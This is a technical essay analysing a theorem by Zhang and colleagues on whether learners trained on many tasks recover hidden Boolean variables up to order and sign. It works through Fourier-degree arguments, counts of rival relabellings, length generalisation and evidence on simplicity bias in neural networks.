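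The conclusion still holds, because each hidden bit is a function of degree 1 and so belongs to F_1. If the relabelling maps F_1 onto itself, then each hidden bit also has degree at most 1 in terms of w. It is not constant, so its degree is exactly 1. We proved earlier that a relabelling whose outputs all have degree 1 is a signed permutation. The map from the features back to the hidden bits is therefore a signed permutation, and so is the relabelling.

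### The recovery theorem

Theorem 4.8 combines these pieces. To draw each task, we choose a number k from 1 to d, with probabilities p_1, ..., p_d that are all positive, and then draw a function uniformly from F_k. The learner must solve every task through d shared features, each +1 or -1, at the lowest total cost. Then, as the number of tasks goes to infinity, the features that minimize this cost are the true bits up to order and sign.

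The first step is to show that the features are a one-to-one relabelling of the settings of the hidden bits z. If two settings produced the same features, the learner would have to give the same answer for both on every task, but with enough tasks, at least one will require different answers. The 2^d settings therefore produce 2^d different feature patterns, which is all the patterns d bits can form.

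As before, the cost of the features per task vanishes. What remains is the average degree of the rewritten tasks:

p_1 × (average over F_1) + p_2 × (average over F_2) + ... + p_d × (average over F_d)

By the lemma, no relabelling lowers any of these averages below its value for the true bits. A signed permutation never changes a degree, so it reaches the minimum in every term. Any other relabelling has a higher average over F_1, and since p_1 is positive, its total is higher too. The proof uses only this property of the probabilities, so it requires tasks of degree 1.

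The theorem compares shared representations with each other, not with direct solutions. Suppose the image bits included every parity of the hidden bits. Every task would then be a weighted sum of image bits, so its direct solution would have degree 1. A learner free to skip the features would then never compute the true bits as a separate step. To conclude that a learner will compute features, and the right ones, we need both savings large enough for Theorem 4.3 and the task distribution of Theorem 4.8.

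The degrees in the proof also count parities, and Theorem 4.12 shows that a network for which simplicity is defined differently may be biased toward other features.

### The costs for two bits

If tasks can take any real value, a task drawn from F_k almost always has degree k, the highest allowed. Its degree is lower only if the coefficients of all its k-bit parities are exactly 0. The probability of this is 0 if we draw the coefficients from a continuous range, and positive but tiny if they have finite precision. For example, if the coefficient of z1z2 has 1,000 equally likely values, including 0, it is 0 in one of 1,000 draws on average. With ten hidden bits and k = 2, all 45 such coefficients would have to be 0.

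We can therefore treat p_k as the share of tasks with degree exactly k. With two hidden bits and p_1 = p_2 = 1/2, we can compare the true bits with the features w = (z1, z1z2). A typical task of degree 1 is 0.3 + 0.5z1 - 1.2z2. In terms of w it becomes 0.3 + 0.5w1 - 1.2w1w2, which has degree 2. A typical task of degree 2 includes all four parities before and after the change, so its degree stays at 2.

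| Tasks drawn from | Probability | Average degree with (z1, z2) | Average degree with (z1, z1z2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| F_2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The true bits score 1.5 per task and the wrong features score 2, where lower is better. The other wrong relabellings of two bits also score 2, because each has z1z2 as one feature and a single bit as the other, up to sign. If p_1 = 0, all tasks come from F_2 and every relabelling scores 2, so the true bits are again tied with the wrong features.

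If we allow only tasks with values ±1, the average degrees are lower, but the true bits still have a lower average than the wrong features. The six functions in F_1 have an average degree of 4/6 with the true bits and 6/6 with the wrong features. The 16 functions in F_2 average 24/16 = 1.5 with either. If F_1 and F_2 are equally likely, the overall average is about 1.08 with the true bits and 1.25 with the wrong features.

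The typical degree also gives a more direct explanation of Theorem 4.4. Almost every real-valued function of d bits has degree d, and keeps that degree after a relabelling. So if tasks are sampled uniformly from all such functions, nearly all of them are as hard as possible whichever features the learner uses. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* instead explains the tie between representations as a balance between tasks that a representation makes easy, such as classifying an image, and tasks it makes hard, such as predicting the colour of the centre pixel. That balance occurs among ±1 functions of two bits, but it has almost no effect when tasks can take any real value.

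### How many tasks are enough

The gap between 1.5 and 2 in the table is p_1. In general, tasks are on average at least p_1 more complex when computed from wrong features than from the true bits. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that even a slight preference for simple tasks is enough, which is true in the limit of infinitely many tasks. With finitely many, a small p_1 matters, because the true bits may themselves be complex to compute from the image.

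The same reasoning gives a sufficient number of tasks if their coefficients come from a continuous range. Computing the true bits has complexity at most d², while computing any other relabelling has complexity at least d, since none of its features is constant. Before any tasks are counted, the true bits can therefore be more complex by at most d² - d. Each task from F_1 adds at least 1 more to the total complexity with the wrong features than with the true bits. Tasks from the other sets almost never add less with the wrong features, because the functions in F_k have too many free coefficients to fit among the functions of lower degree. The true bits must therefore have the lowest total complexity once the sample contains more than d² - d tasks of degree 1.

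Three degree-1 tasks are enough with two hidden bits, and 91 are enough with ten. If only 1% of tasks have degree 1, a learner with ten hidden bits would need about 9,100 tasks to see 91 of them. These are worst-case counts, since the true bits will often have a score much lower than d².

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of tasks by training small networks on 1, 4, 8 or 64 tasks at once, using ten hidden bits and ten image bits. Each task was a random parity of at most k hidden bits, with k set to 2, 3 or 4. One three-layer network computed features shared by all tasks, and a separate three-layer network for each task computed the answer. The researchers fitted a linear probe, which predicts each hidden bit with a weighted sum of the learned features. For all three values of k, the probe's error was much lower with 64 tasks than with one.

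This supports the claim that many tasks help, but it does not test recovery up to order and sign, because a linear probe can succeed even if every feature is a mixture of several hidden bits. Some of the tasks may also have trained the network to output hidden bits directly. If every parity of one or two bits was equally likely, 64 draws would include about seven of the ten hidden bits as tasks. The result for k = 4 is more informative, because the same calculation gives only one or two bits.

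### What recovery makes possible

Two learners that both solve every training task can still differ on scenes missing from the training data if only one of them has the true bits. Zhang and colleagues study this with a test from *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023). In training, at most r of the hidden bits are -1 at the same time, while in the test all settings of the bits are equally likely. The test models length generalisation, which means solving longer problems than those in the training data. If +1 stands for an empty position, the number of -1s is the length of the problem.

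For example, in the three-bit scene with r = 2, training includes every setting except (-1, -1, -1), so the learner never sees a daytime indoor scene with no animal. The image bits are still x1 = z1, x2 = z1z2 and x3 = z1z2z3. The new task is to say whether "is there an animal?" and "is it night?" have the same answer, which is z1z3 in the true bits and x1x2x3 in the image bits.

A learner that works directly from the image can find something simpler than x1x2x3. The missing scene would have the image (-1, +1, -1), so (1 - x1)(1 + x2)(1 - x3) is 0 on every training image. Subtracting this product from x1x2x3 cancels the term of degree 3 and leaves a polynomial of degree 2:

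-1 + x1 - x2 + x3 + x1x2 - x1x3 + x2x3

This polynomial is right on all seven training images. On the missing image it gives -7, where the correct answer is +1. The squared error there is 64, so the average squared error over the eight scenes is 8.

A learner that already has the true bits can solve the task with z1z3, which has degree 2. It could add any multiple of (1 - z1)(1 - z2)(1 - z3) without changing its answers in training, but this would raise the degree to 3. A learner that prefers low degree therefore chooses z1z3, which is also correct on the missing scene.

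This works in general because of a uniqueness result by Abbe and colleagues. If the training data contain every setting with at most r bits equal to -1, then for any task, exactly one function of degree at most r fits it on those settings. To see why, let y_i be 1 when z_i is -1 and 0 otherwise, and write the function as a polynomial in the y's. The setting with no -1s determines the constant. Each setting with a single -1 then determines the coefficient of one y, each setting with two determines the coefficient of one pair, and so on up to r. If the true task has degree at most r in the hidden bits, it must be the function that the learner finds.

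Theorem 4.9 makes the general comparison for a parity task that has high degree q in the image but degree at most r in the true bits. On the test, the lowest-degree direct solution has a mean squared error above 1, which is worse than always answering 0. The learner with the true bits has an error of 0.

As in the earlier argument about missing patterns, let k be the base-2 logarithm of the number of training settings, rounded up. Any k + 1 image bits have a pattern that is missing from training, so the direct solution never needs a degree above k. If q is larger than k and every pattern of image bits can occur in the test, the direct solution is perpendicular to the parity it should match. Its mean squared error is then 1 plus the average of its square. In the example, the polynomial has seven coefficients, each 1 or -1, and no x1x2x3 term, so its error is 1 + 7 = 8.

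Having the true bits doesn't help if the task has degree above r in them. For example, if z1 and z2 are never both -1 in training, then z1z2 = z1 + z2 - 1 on every training scene. A learner biased toward low degree will learn the right-hand side, which gives -3 instead of +1 when both bits are -1. Abbe and colleagues prove that for a parity of s hidden bits, with s greater than r, the test loss is larger than the square of the binomial coefficient "s - 1 choose r". With ten bits and r = 3, this bound is 84² = 7,056.

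The learner must also have found the true bits before the restricted training began. Theorem 4.8 assumes that every setting can occur, and a learner that never saw the missing scene could compute z2 with a formula that gives the wrong value for it. Theorem 4.9 therefore describes a model that learned its features from varied data and later learned a new task from narrower data.

In the accompanying experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the true bits to the network instead of having it learn them. They used ten hidden bits, with r = 2 in training, and two tasks that simplify to z1z5 and z2z3 + 0.5z6 in the true bits, both of degree 2. The networks that received the true bits generalised to the test settings, while those that worked from the image bits did not. This confirms that the true bits are useful for such tasks, but not that a network would find them.

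### Linear directions in language models

Researchers have found directions in the activations of language models that track facts such as the time and place a text describes, or whether a statement is true. Zhang and colleagues present Theorem 4.8 as a provable, Boolean version of this finding. Signed permutations are exactly the relabellings whose outputs all have degree 1, which means each output is linear. The theorem therefore describes a learner whose features are linear in the hidden variables even though many of its tasks are not.

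The theorem's conclusion is stronger than the finding about language models. It assigns each hidden bit its own feature, whereas a direction in a language model may combine thousands of activations.

The conclusion that only order and sign are left open depends on the assumption that features are +1 or -1. If features could take any real value, an argument from degree could recover the hidden bits only up to linear mixing. This weaker result would still predict that a weighted sum of the features tracks each fact, as researchers have found in language models.

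Zhang and colleagues also suggest that predicting the next word amounts to solving many tasks at once. For the theorem to apply, enough of those tasks would have to be simple functions of the facts behind the text. They support this with the general observation that real-world data are highly compressible, but they do not measure the degree of any task that a language model learns.

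## Testing whether the proof covers a given set of tasks

Theorem 4.8 assumes that every probability p_1, ..., p_d is positive, that the number of tasks is unlimited, that every setting of the hidden bits can occur, and that the learner has exactly d features. Few real sets of tasks meet all these conditions. Several of the probabilities can be zero without changing the result, but with other failures, many wrong solutions do as well as the true bits.

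### Which relabellings survive

The key lemma of the proof gives a test for the task probabilities. With unlimited tasks, the features w = T(z) do exactly as well as the true bits when, and only when, T maps F_k, the set of functions of degree at most k, onto itself for every k with p_k above 0. The tasks determine the features up to order and sign if the only such T are the signed permutations.

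To apply the test, we only have to rewrite parities of at most k bits in terms of the new features. Every function in F_k is a weighted sum of these parities, so if each parity has degree at most k in the new features, every function in F_k does too.

1. List every k below d with p_k above 0. We can ignore k = d, because F_d contains all functions and every relabelling preserves it.
2. Choose a rival T and write each hidden bit in terms of its features.
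3. For each k on the list, multiply out the parities of at most k hidden bits.
4. If any of them has degree above k in the features, the tasks rule out T. Otherwise T survives.

Tasks drawn with k = 1 rule out the rival w = (z1, z1z2, z3) from the three-bit scene, because z2 = w1w2 has degree 2 in w. Tasks drawn with k = 2 also rule it out, because z2z3 = w1w2w3 has degree 3. We could instead write parities of the features in terms of the hidden bits, since T preserves F_k if and only if its inverse does.

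### When a hidden bit is a training label

If p_1 is positive, the tasks pass the test, because only signed permutations preserve F_1. But a positive p_1 is a strong assumption. If the tasks have yes/no answers, every non-constant task of degree 1 is a hidden bit or its negation, so the learner receives that bit as a training label. If the answers can be any number, a task of degree 1 is a weighted sum of the hidden bits, and d such tasks with sufficiently different weights give linear equations that determine all the bits. Some results on Boolean factor models similarly require certain observed variables to depend on only one hidden bit, although *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (2026) gives a more general condition.

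Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in Remark C.11, writing that the hidden variables are "essentially observed as task outputs". The theorem's setting still differs from ordinary supervised learning because the learner isn't told which tasks are the labels. But to confirm that p_1 is positive, a person must identify tasks whose outputs are hidden bits, and so must already know what some of the hidden bits are.

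Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that such tasks become exponentially rare as d grows. This makes the theorem harder to use, although it makes the premise more plausible. As stated earlier, d² - d tasks of degree 1 are sufficient. If p_1 were 2^(-d), a learner would need about 92,000 tasks to see that many with ten hidden bits, and about 400 million with twenty.

### Three bits without degree-1 tasks

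Zhang and colleagues show in Example C.12 that the premise is sometimes necessary. Their rival set of features for three bits is w = (z1, z1z2, z1z3). In the toy scene, the second feature is whether "animal" and "outdoors" have the same answer, and the third is whether "animal" and "night" do.

| Parity of the true bits | Degree | In the rival features | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | w1 | 1 |
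| z2 | 1 | w1w2 | 2 |
| z3 | 1 | w1w3 | 2 |
| z1z2 | 2 | w2 | 1 |
| z1z3 | 2 | w3 | 1 |
| z2z3 | 2 | w2w3 | 2 |
| z1z2z3 | 3 | w1w2w3 | 3 |

Under the rival, every parity of one or two bits has degree at most 2, so the rival preserves F_2. If p_1 = 0, the rival ties with the true bits.

Nothing else about the new variables marks them as artificial either. In *The Stochastic complexity of spin models*, Beretta, Battistin and colleagues (2017) study statistical models built from products of ±1 variables. They show that a model's complexity, the number of bits needed to specify its parameters, stays the same under any change of variables that turns every product into another product. Such a change can turn a product of two variables into a single variable or into a product of many, so a model with only low-order products is not necessarily simpler.

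With three bits, we can count the survivors, which are the relabellings T that preserve F_2. F_2 consists of the functions in which z1z2z3 has coefficient 0, which are the functions perpendicular to z1z2z3. A relabelling only reorders the eight settings, so perpendicular functions stay perpendicular. T therefore preserves F_2 exactly when it maps z1z2z3 to itself or its negation. Since z1z2z3 is +1 at four settings and -1 at the other four, T must either map each group of four to itself or swap the groups, and it may reorder the settings within each group freely. That gives 2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152 survivors, of which 48 are signed permutations.

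Many of the 1,152 relabellings are stranger than Example C.12. One of them swaps "animal" and "outdoors" only at night. Tasks of degree at most 2 don't rule it out, because a swap doesn't change the product of the three bits. These tasks still help, since they eliminate 34 of every 35 relabellings.

### Tasks bounded only at even degrees

Example C.12 extends to any number of bits. (Zhang and colleagues give only the three-bit case, and the extension is worked out here.) Let w1 = z1 and wi = z1zi for every other i. This relabelling is its own inverse, so zi = w1wi. When we rewrite a parity, each of its bits other than z1 contributes a factor w1, and these factors cancel in pairs. Three things can happen:

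- A parity of an even number of bits that includes z1 gets shorter by one. For example, z1z2 becomes w2.
- A parity of an odd number of bits that doesn't include z1 gets longer by one. For example, z2 becomes w1w2, and z2z3z4 becomes w1w2w3w4.
- Every other parity keeps its length.

Only parities of an odd number of bits can grow. If k is even, any parity of at most k bits that grows must start with at most k - 1 bits, so it ends with at most k. The rival therefore preserves F_k for every even k. With ten hidden bits and tasks drawn from F_2, F_4, F_6, F_8 and F_10, nine of the ten features can be wrong without any number of tasks revealing the error.

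For odd k below d, the rival fails, because a parity of k bits without z1 grows to k + 1.

### Are such cases rare?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the requirement of degree-1 tasks can be dropped in many settings. They state that when there is a fourth hidden bit, no fourth feature can extend (z1, z1z2, z1z3) to a relabelling that preserves both F_2 and F_3. This is easy to confirm because, as in the three-bit count, preserving F_3 requires the product of all four features to equal z1z2z3z4 or its negation. The first three features multiply to z1z2z3, so the fourth must be z4 or its negation. The product of the second and fourth features is then z1z2z4 up to sign, which has degree 3, so the relabelling doesn't preserve F_2.

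This excludes only one way of building a rival, and Zhang and colleagues leave a general proof to future work. We found no published proof or refutation. We worked out the argument below ourselves, except for the two symmetry groups it uses at the end. For every k, it determines which rivals survive.

1. For two settings x and y, let u_i be +1 if they agree on bit i and -1 if they differ. Give the pair a score: for every set of at most k bits, multiply the u_i in the set, then add up the results. (The empty set contributes 1.)
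2. A relabelling that preserves F_k also preserves this score. The score is the sum of χ_S(x)χ_S(y) over the parities of at most k bits, which are perpendicular functions of length 1 that together span F_k. Any other such collection gives the same sum, because it is a rotation of the first. If T preserves F_k, the parities rewritten through T are another such collection.
3. Suppose x and y differ on bit i. Adding i to a set flips the sign of its product, so each set without i cancels the same set with i added. The only sets left over are those with exactly k bits and without i, because adding i would make them too large. The score is therefore the sum of the products over all sets of k bits chosen from the other d - 1.
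4. For k from 1 to d - 2, the score reaches its maximum only if every one of these products is +1. If x and y agreed on one of the other bits and differed on another, exchanging these two bits in a set would flip the sign of its product. So x and y must agree on all the other bits, or differ on all of them with k even.

The highest-scoring pairs are therefore the pairs of settings that differ in a single bit and, if k is even, the pairs that differ in every bit. T must map each highest-scoring pair to a highest-scoring pair.

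For odd k up to d - 2, this means that T preserves the hypercube, the graph that joins settings differing in one bit. Mirafzal (2011) notes in *Some other algebraic properties of folded hypercubes* that the hypercube's symmetries consist of reordering the bits and flipping them. These are the signed permutations, so one positive p_k with k odd and in this range is enough.

For even k up to d - 2, T preserves the folded hypercube, the graph that joins settings differing in one bit or in every bit. Mirafzal proves that this graph has 2^d × (d + 1)! symmetries when d is greater than 3. Each is either a signed permutation or a relabelling that multiplies all the other bits by one chosen bit and then applies a signed permutation. As shown earlier, all of these preserve F_k for even k, so T can be any of them. With four bits there are 1,920 symmetries, of which 384 are signed permutations.

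Intuitively, the factor of d + 1 comes from the choice of a reference bit. We can think of each hidden bit as its agreement with a reference bit z0 that is always +1. The parities of one or two bits are then all the products of two different bits among z0, ..., zd, and we can't tell from these products which bit was the reference. If we choose z1 instead, the other features become z1z2, z1z3 and so on. Deza, Goldengorin and Pasechnik (2003) report in *The isometries of the cut, metric and hypermetric cones* that the cut polytope, a solid whose corners are the ways of splitting n points into two groups, has 2^(n-1) × n! symmetries for n of at least 5. Setting n = d + 1 gives the same count as here.

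In the remaining case, k = d - 1, there is only one set of d - 1 other bits, and its product is +1 when x and y differ in an odd number of bits. T therefore only has to preserve the division of the settings by the parity of all d bits, as in the three-bit example. *Symmetry Parameters of Various Hypercube Families* (2021) describes the folded hypercube on three bits the same way, as two groups of four settings with every setting in one group joined to every setting in the other.

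For four hidden bits, the results are as follows.

| Values of k with p_k above 0 (k = 4 may be added to any row) | Surviving relabellings |
|---|---|
| 1, with or without others | 384 |
| 2 and 3 | 384 |
| 2 only | 1,920 |
| 3 only | About 3.3 billion |
| 4 only | About 21 trillion |

Tasks with k = 2 and tasks with k = 3 each allow wrong solutions, but no wrong solution fits both. The same is true for any even d if p_(d-1) and p_k are both positive for some even k from 2 to d - 2. Otherwise, without degree-1 tasks, ruling out wrong solutions requires p_k to be positive for some odd k from 3 to d - 2.

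The conjecture is therefore correct in the form that matters most for Theorem 4.8. If p_2, ..., p_d are all positive, p_1 can be 0 when there are at least four hidden bits, but not when there are two or three. There are also exceptions at larger d, because tasks bounded only at even degrees fail for any number of bits.

The first author's later blog post, *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?*, gives a looser condition that is not sufficient. It requires the task distribution to place "higher density than the uniform distribution on sufficiently low-degree tasks". Suppose we draw half the tasks from F_2 and half from all functions of three or more bits. Every function of degree 1 or 2 is then more likely than under uniform sampling, but (z1, z1z2, ..., z1zd) still ties with the true bits. It is safer to use the paper's condition or the test above.

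### Counting the degrees in a particular list

The test assumes that we draw uniformly from all functions of degree at most k. Many real lists of tasks don't resemble such a sample, and for them adding up the degrees directly is safer.

Tasks of degree exactly 2 can lead a learner to the wrong features. Suppose a learner trains on only three tasks, z1z2, z1z3 and z2z3. Their total degree is 6 in the true bits but only 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 in the features (z1, z1z2, z1z3). The learner will prefer these features to the true bits, unless the true bits are sufficiently easier to compute from the image.

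Adding z1, z2 and z3 to the list makes every hidden bit a training label, but the total is 9 with either set of features. A tie is broken when there are more single-bit tasks than the two-bit tasks can offset. Repeating the tasks z2 and z3 once each, for example, raises the total to 11 with the true bits and to at least 12 with any features that aren't a signed permutation of them.

The way we sample tasks can therefore decide the outcome. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the tasks were random parities of at most k of ten hidden bits. Suppose all such parities were equally likely. For k = 2, the degrees of the 55 parities add up to 100 both in the true bits and in the rival features (z1, z1z2, ..., z1z10). The two also tie for k = 4, but for k = 3 the total is 460 with the true bits and 544 with the rival. If the researchers instead chose the number of bits first, uniformly from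 1 to k, single bits would be more common, and for k = 2 the average degree would be 1.5 with the true bits and 1.85 with the rival.

A linear probe on the rival features would fail for nine of the ten bits, but training on more tasks reduced the probe's error for all three values of k. So either the sampling favoured single bits, or something other than the degree of the tasks kept the networks from learning the rival features when k was 2 or 4.

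### A limited number of tasks

The true bits can be harder to compute from the image than a rival, by a degree of up to d² - d. With finitely many tasks, the reduction in degree on the tasks has to offset this difference. If the true bits lower the degree by s per task on average, about (d² - d)/s tasks are enough.

When the coefficients of the tasks can take any real value, s is at least the sum of p_k over every k for which the rival doesn't preserve F_k. With three hidden bits and p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1/3, the rival (z1, z1z2, z1z3) preserves every F_k except F_1, so s = 1/3 and about 6/(1/3) = 18 tasks are enough. With four bits, no degree-1 tasks, and p_2 = p_3 = p_4 = 1/3, every rival fails to preserve F_2 or F_3, so s is at least 1/3 and about 12/(1/3) = 36 tasks are enough.

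These are averages, so a particular sample may fall short. In the three-bit case, ruling out the worst rival requires seven tasks of degree 1, but 18 draws contain only six on average. It takes 33 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least seven.

The actual case may also be much better than the worst case. In the earlier example with image bits z1, z1z2 and z1z2z3, the true bits have a total degree of 5 in the image, and no three usable features can have a total below 3. The true bits' total is therefore at most 2 higher than any alternative's, so three tasks of degree 1 are enough to favour the true bits over every other set of shared features.

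Each yes/no task provides less information. With ten hidden bits, F_1 contains 22 yes/no functions: the two constants, and each bit and its negation. If a rival has only one wrong feature, just two of the 22 become harder. But one wrong feature can reduce the work of computing the features by as much as 9, and offsetting that saving takes 9 × 11 = 99 draws from F_1 on average. Most of these draws repeat earlier ones. The theorem adds the work of a repeated task every time, but a network that has already learned a task may not need any extra machinery to do it again. For yes/no tasks, the assumption of unlimited tasks is therefore harder to justify than it seems.

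### The wrong number of features

Theorem 4.8 assumes the learner has exactly as many features as there are hidden bits. Nobody knows this number for real data, and too many features can be as harmful as too few.

If there are two hidden bits but three features, the learner can compute z1, z2 and z1z2, and every task is then a weighted sum of the features. When tasks have real-valued coefficients and half come from F_1 and half from F_2, the average degree falls from 1.5 to 1. With many tasks, the extra feature adds almost no complexity per task, so a learner that prefers low degree will use it for a combination of the true bits.

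A tied solution may not contain both true bits. Every task is a weighted sum of three features and the constant 1 if none of those four is a weighted sum of the others. To count the triples that meet this condition, we can flip signs so that each feature is +1 when both hidden bits are +1, and multiply the resulting count by 2³ = 8. Each feature is then determined by its values at the other three settings of the bits. Writing 1 for -1 and 0 for +1 turns a triple into a 3 × 3 table of zeros and ones, and the triple meets the condition when the table's rows are linearly independent. This is true of 174 of the 512 possible tables, so there are 8 × 174 = 1,392 tied solutions. Only 240 of them contain both true bits up to sign.

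With too few features, no exact solution exists, and the learner has to choose which errors to make. Suppose it has two features for three hidden bits, and the tasks ask for each bit equally often. The eight settings of the bits must share four feature patterns. Each pattern can give all three right answers for only one setting, so at least four settings have an error, and the learner averages at least half an error per scene if all scenes are equally likely. It can reach this minimum by keeping z1 and z2 and guessing z3. It can also reach it by using one pattern for scenes where at least two of the facts are true, one for scenes where only "animal" is true or none are, one for scenes where only "outdoors" is true, and one for scenes where only "night" is true. In this second solution, neither feature matches a hidden bit.

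A similar problem arises if no task depends on some hidden bit, because the learner then has no reason to represent that bit and can use the spare feature for something else. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that recovering every hidden variable is often unnecessary. For example, a robot that handles objects needs their positions but not the lighting. They prove that a penalty favouring few links between tasks and variables can separate the variables that matter for a task from the rest, without assuming that the variables are bits. Zhang and colleagues make that assumption, which Zheng, Feng and colleagues consider potentially too restrictive. But separating the relevant variables from the rest is a weaker result than identifying each relevant variable.

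### Hidden bits that determine one another

Even with the right number of features, the theorem can fail if some settings never occur. Suppose z3 = z1z2 in every scene. Then only four of the eight settings are possible, and every task is a weighted sum of 1, z1, z2 and z3. This is the same as having two hidden bits and three features, so 1,392 triples tie, of which 48 are (z1, z2, z3) up to order and sign. No choice of tasks can break the tie, because every non-constant task has degree 1 with all 1,392 triples.

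In a more common kind of dependence, one fact implies another. If animals never appear indoors, then "animal" and "outdoors" have three possible settings: an animal outdoors, an empty outdoor scene and an empty indoor scene. The learner could replace "outdoors" with "empty outdoor scene", and every task about these two facts would still be a weighted sum of its features. In total, 24 pairs of features tie, and only eight are the original pair up to order and sign.

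Correlation alone doesn't break the theorem. If z3 equals z1z2 in 99.9% of scenes, all eight settings still occur, and the degree of a task doesn't depend on how often each setting occurs. But the theorem assumes that the learner answers every task correctly in every possible scene. A learner that is allowed one error in a thousand can treat z3 and z1z2 as equal, and its features may then be any of the tied solutions.

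With a few labelled attributes, we can tabulate the combinations in the data and see which are missing. Twenty binary attributes have more than a million combinations, so most datasets will lack some of them, and it will be hard to tell whether a missing combination is impossible or merely rare.

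## Checking which functions the network finds simple

Even with the right tasks and the right number of features, the theorem can fail because it assumes that the learner minimises Fourier degree, which makes a product of two features more complex than either feature alone. A real network builds functions from weighted sums and simple nonlinear units, not from parities, so other functions may be simple for it to represent. Theorem 4.12 of Zhang and colleagues describes what can happen in that case.

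### Changing the building blocks

Parities are one set of building blocks, but any 2^d functions work if every function of d bits can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A basis change U replaces each parity χ_S with another function U(χ_S), which has the same complexity as the parity, namely the number of bits in S. Any other function is as complex as the most complex block in its weighted sum.

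Zhang and colleagues call U compatible if U(χ_S) always has the same Fourier degree as χ_S. If U is compatible, the learner still recovers the true bits up to order and sign. For example, let the learner's features be u1, ..., ud, and let y_i = (1 - u_i)/2, which is 1 when u_i is -1 and 0 otherwise. A product of k different y_i is an AND test that equals 1 exactly when all k features are -1, and it expands to a polynomial of degree k. A learner that builds functions from these tests is therefore compatible. Tests on at most k features generate exactly the functions of degree at most k, so every function has the same complexity as when the learner builds it from the parities χ_S.

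The theorem also states that for some incompatible basis changes, the best features are not the true bits. In these cases, at least one hidden bit is a function of degree k or more in the learned features, where k depends on the basis.

### A network that settles on products

Suppose a network with three features finds u1, u1u2 and u1u3 as cheap as the original learner finds single features.

| Function of the features | Fourier degree | Cost to this network |
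|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 1 |
| u2 | 1 | 2 |
| u3 | 1 | 2 |
| u1u2 | 2 | 1 |
| u1u3 | 2 | 1 |
| u2u3 | 2 | 2 |
| u1u2u3 | 3 | 3 |

The feature u2 has complexity 2 because the network has to build it as u1 × u1u2. If the features are the true bits, the three tasks z1, z2 and z3 have a total complexity of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If the features are (z1, z1z2, z1z3), then z2 = u1u2 and z3 = u1u3, so the total is only 3. With these features, the combinations that are simple for this network are the true bits, so every task's complexity equals its degree in z. No other features can do better on average, by the same argument as in Theorem 4.8.

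Exactly 48 of the 40,320 relabellings reach the minimum, the same number as in the original theorem, so the answer is just as tightly determined. All 48 consist of one hidden bit and its products with the other two, up to sign. The single bit is z1 in 16 of them and z2 or z3 in the rest. A researcher who trained this network many times would keep finding one feature for "animal" and another for "animal and outdoors have the same answer", or a variant built around another fact, but never the three facts as separate features.

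The published proof constructs its example differently, by exchanging every single bit with a parity of k bits. That can't work when k is even, because flipping all the features at once would leave every hidden bit unchanged, and two patterns of features would then represent the same scene. The theorem is still correct, since we can exchange just one bit, z1, with z1z2...zk.

We can also keep the same learner and change the tasks. If the tasks have low degree in w = (z1, z1z2, z1z3), an ordinary low-degree learner recovers w up to order and sign, by Theorem 4.8 with the variables renamed. So in these theorems the "true" variables are the ones in which the tasks are simple, and the learner recovers them only if the same kind of functions are simple for the learner.

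This is less damaging than it sounds, because people don't choose real tasks by a procedure that treats z and w alike. They often need to know whether an animal is present, but hardly ever whether that answer matches the answer to "is it outdoors?". If real tasks favour some variables this strongly, we can reasonably call those variables the true ones. But this defence depends on which tasks are common and which functions are simple for networks to compute, and no theorem can establish either.

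### Do networks prefer low degree?

Zhang and colleagues base their assumption mainly on two earlier studies. In one of them, Abbe and colleagues withheld some settings of the input bits during training and asked which function a network would choose among all those that fit the rest. For example, suppose the task is the majority of three votes, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote -1 in the training data. On those data the majority, which has degree 3, equals a polynomial of degree 2:

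(x1 + x2 + 2x3 - x1x3 - x2x3)/2

When voters 1 and 2 both vote -1, this function gives +1 or -3, depending on the third vote. The correct answer is -1 either way, so the network's answers on the withheld settings show which function it learned. Anyone who can control the inputs can run the same check on their own architecture.

Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the lower-degree function in three kinds of network simple enough to analyse: random-feature models, diagonal linear networks and two-layer linear networks. More exactly, these networks put as little weight as possible on the largest parities, then on the next largest, and so on. In experiments, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) tended to do the same when they could use the whole input. This tendency was weaker with very large learning rates, and it could fade when the target depended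 on many bits or when the transformer could use only earlier inputs, as language models do.

This evidence does not directly apply to Theorem 4.8. Abbe and colleagues compared functions that give different answers on some inputs, but the theorem's two solutions, one using (z1, z2, z3) and the other (z1, z1z2, z3), give the same answer on every possible image. They differ only in how the network splits the computation between its features and the functions applied to them. A bias toward simple functions overall helps only if it also applies to these parts.

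The other study, *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022), measured sensitivity instead. It compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one item at a time. Both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. When the target depended on only a few bits and had low sensitivity, transformers generalised almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

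The average sensitivity of a ±1 function is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. It equals the average size of the function's parities, weighted by their squared coefficients. Sensitivity therefore depends mainly on the parities that carry most of the weight, while degree depends only on the largest parity. The table compares both with the number of ReLU units that a network with one hidden layer needs to compute the function. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise.

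| Function | Fourier degree | Average sensitivity | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(z1, z2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| z1z2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| "Are all ten bits +1?" | 10 | 0.02 | 1 |

The last function has degree 10 but needs only one unit, because it equals -1 + ReLU(z1 + ... + z10 - 8). The product z1z2 needs two units and can be written as ReLU(z1 + z2) + ReLU(-z1 - z2) - 1. A learner that minimised sensitivity or the number of units would therefore rank functions differently from one that minimised degree.

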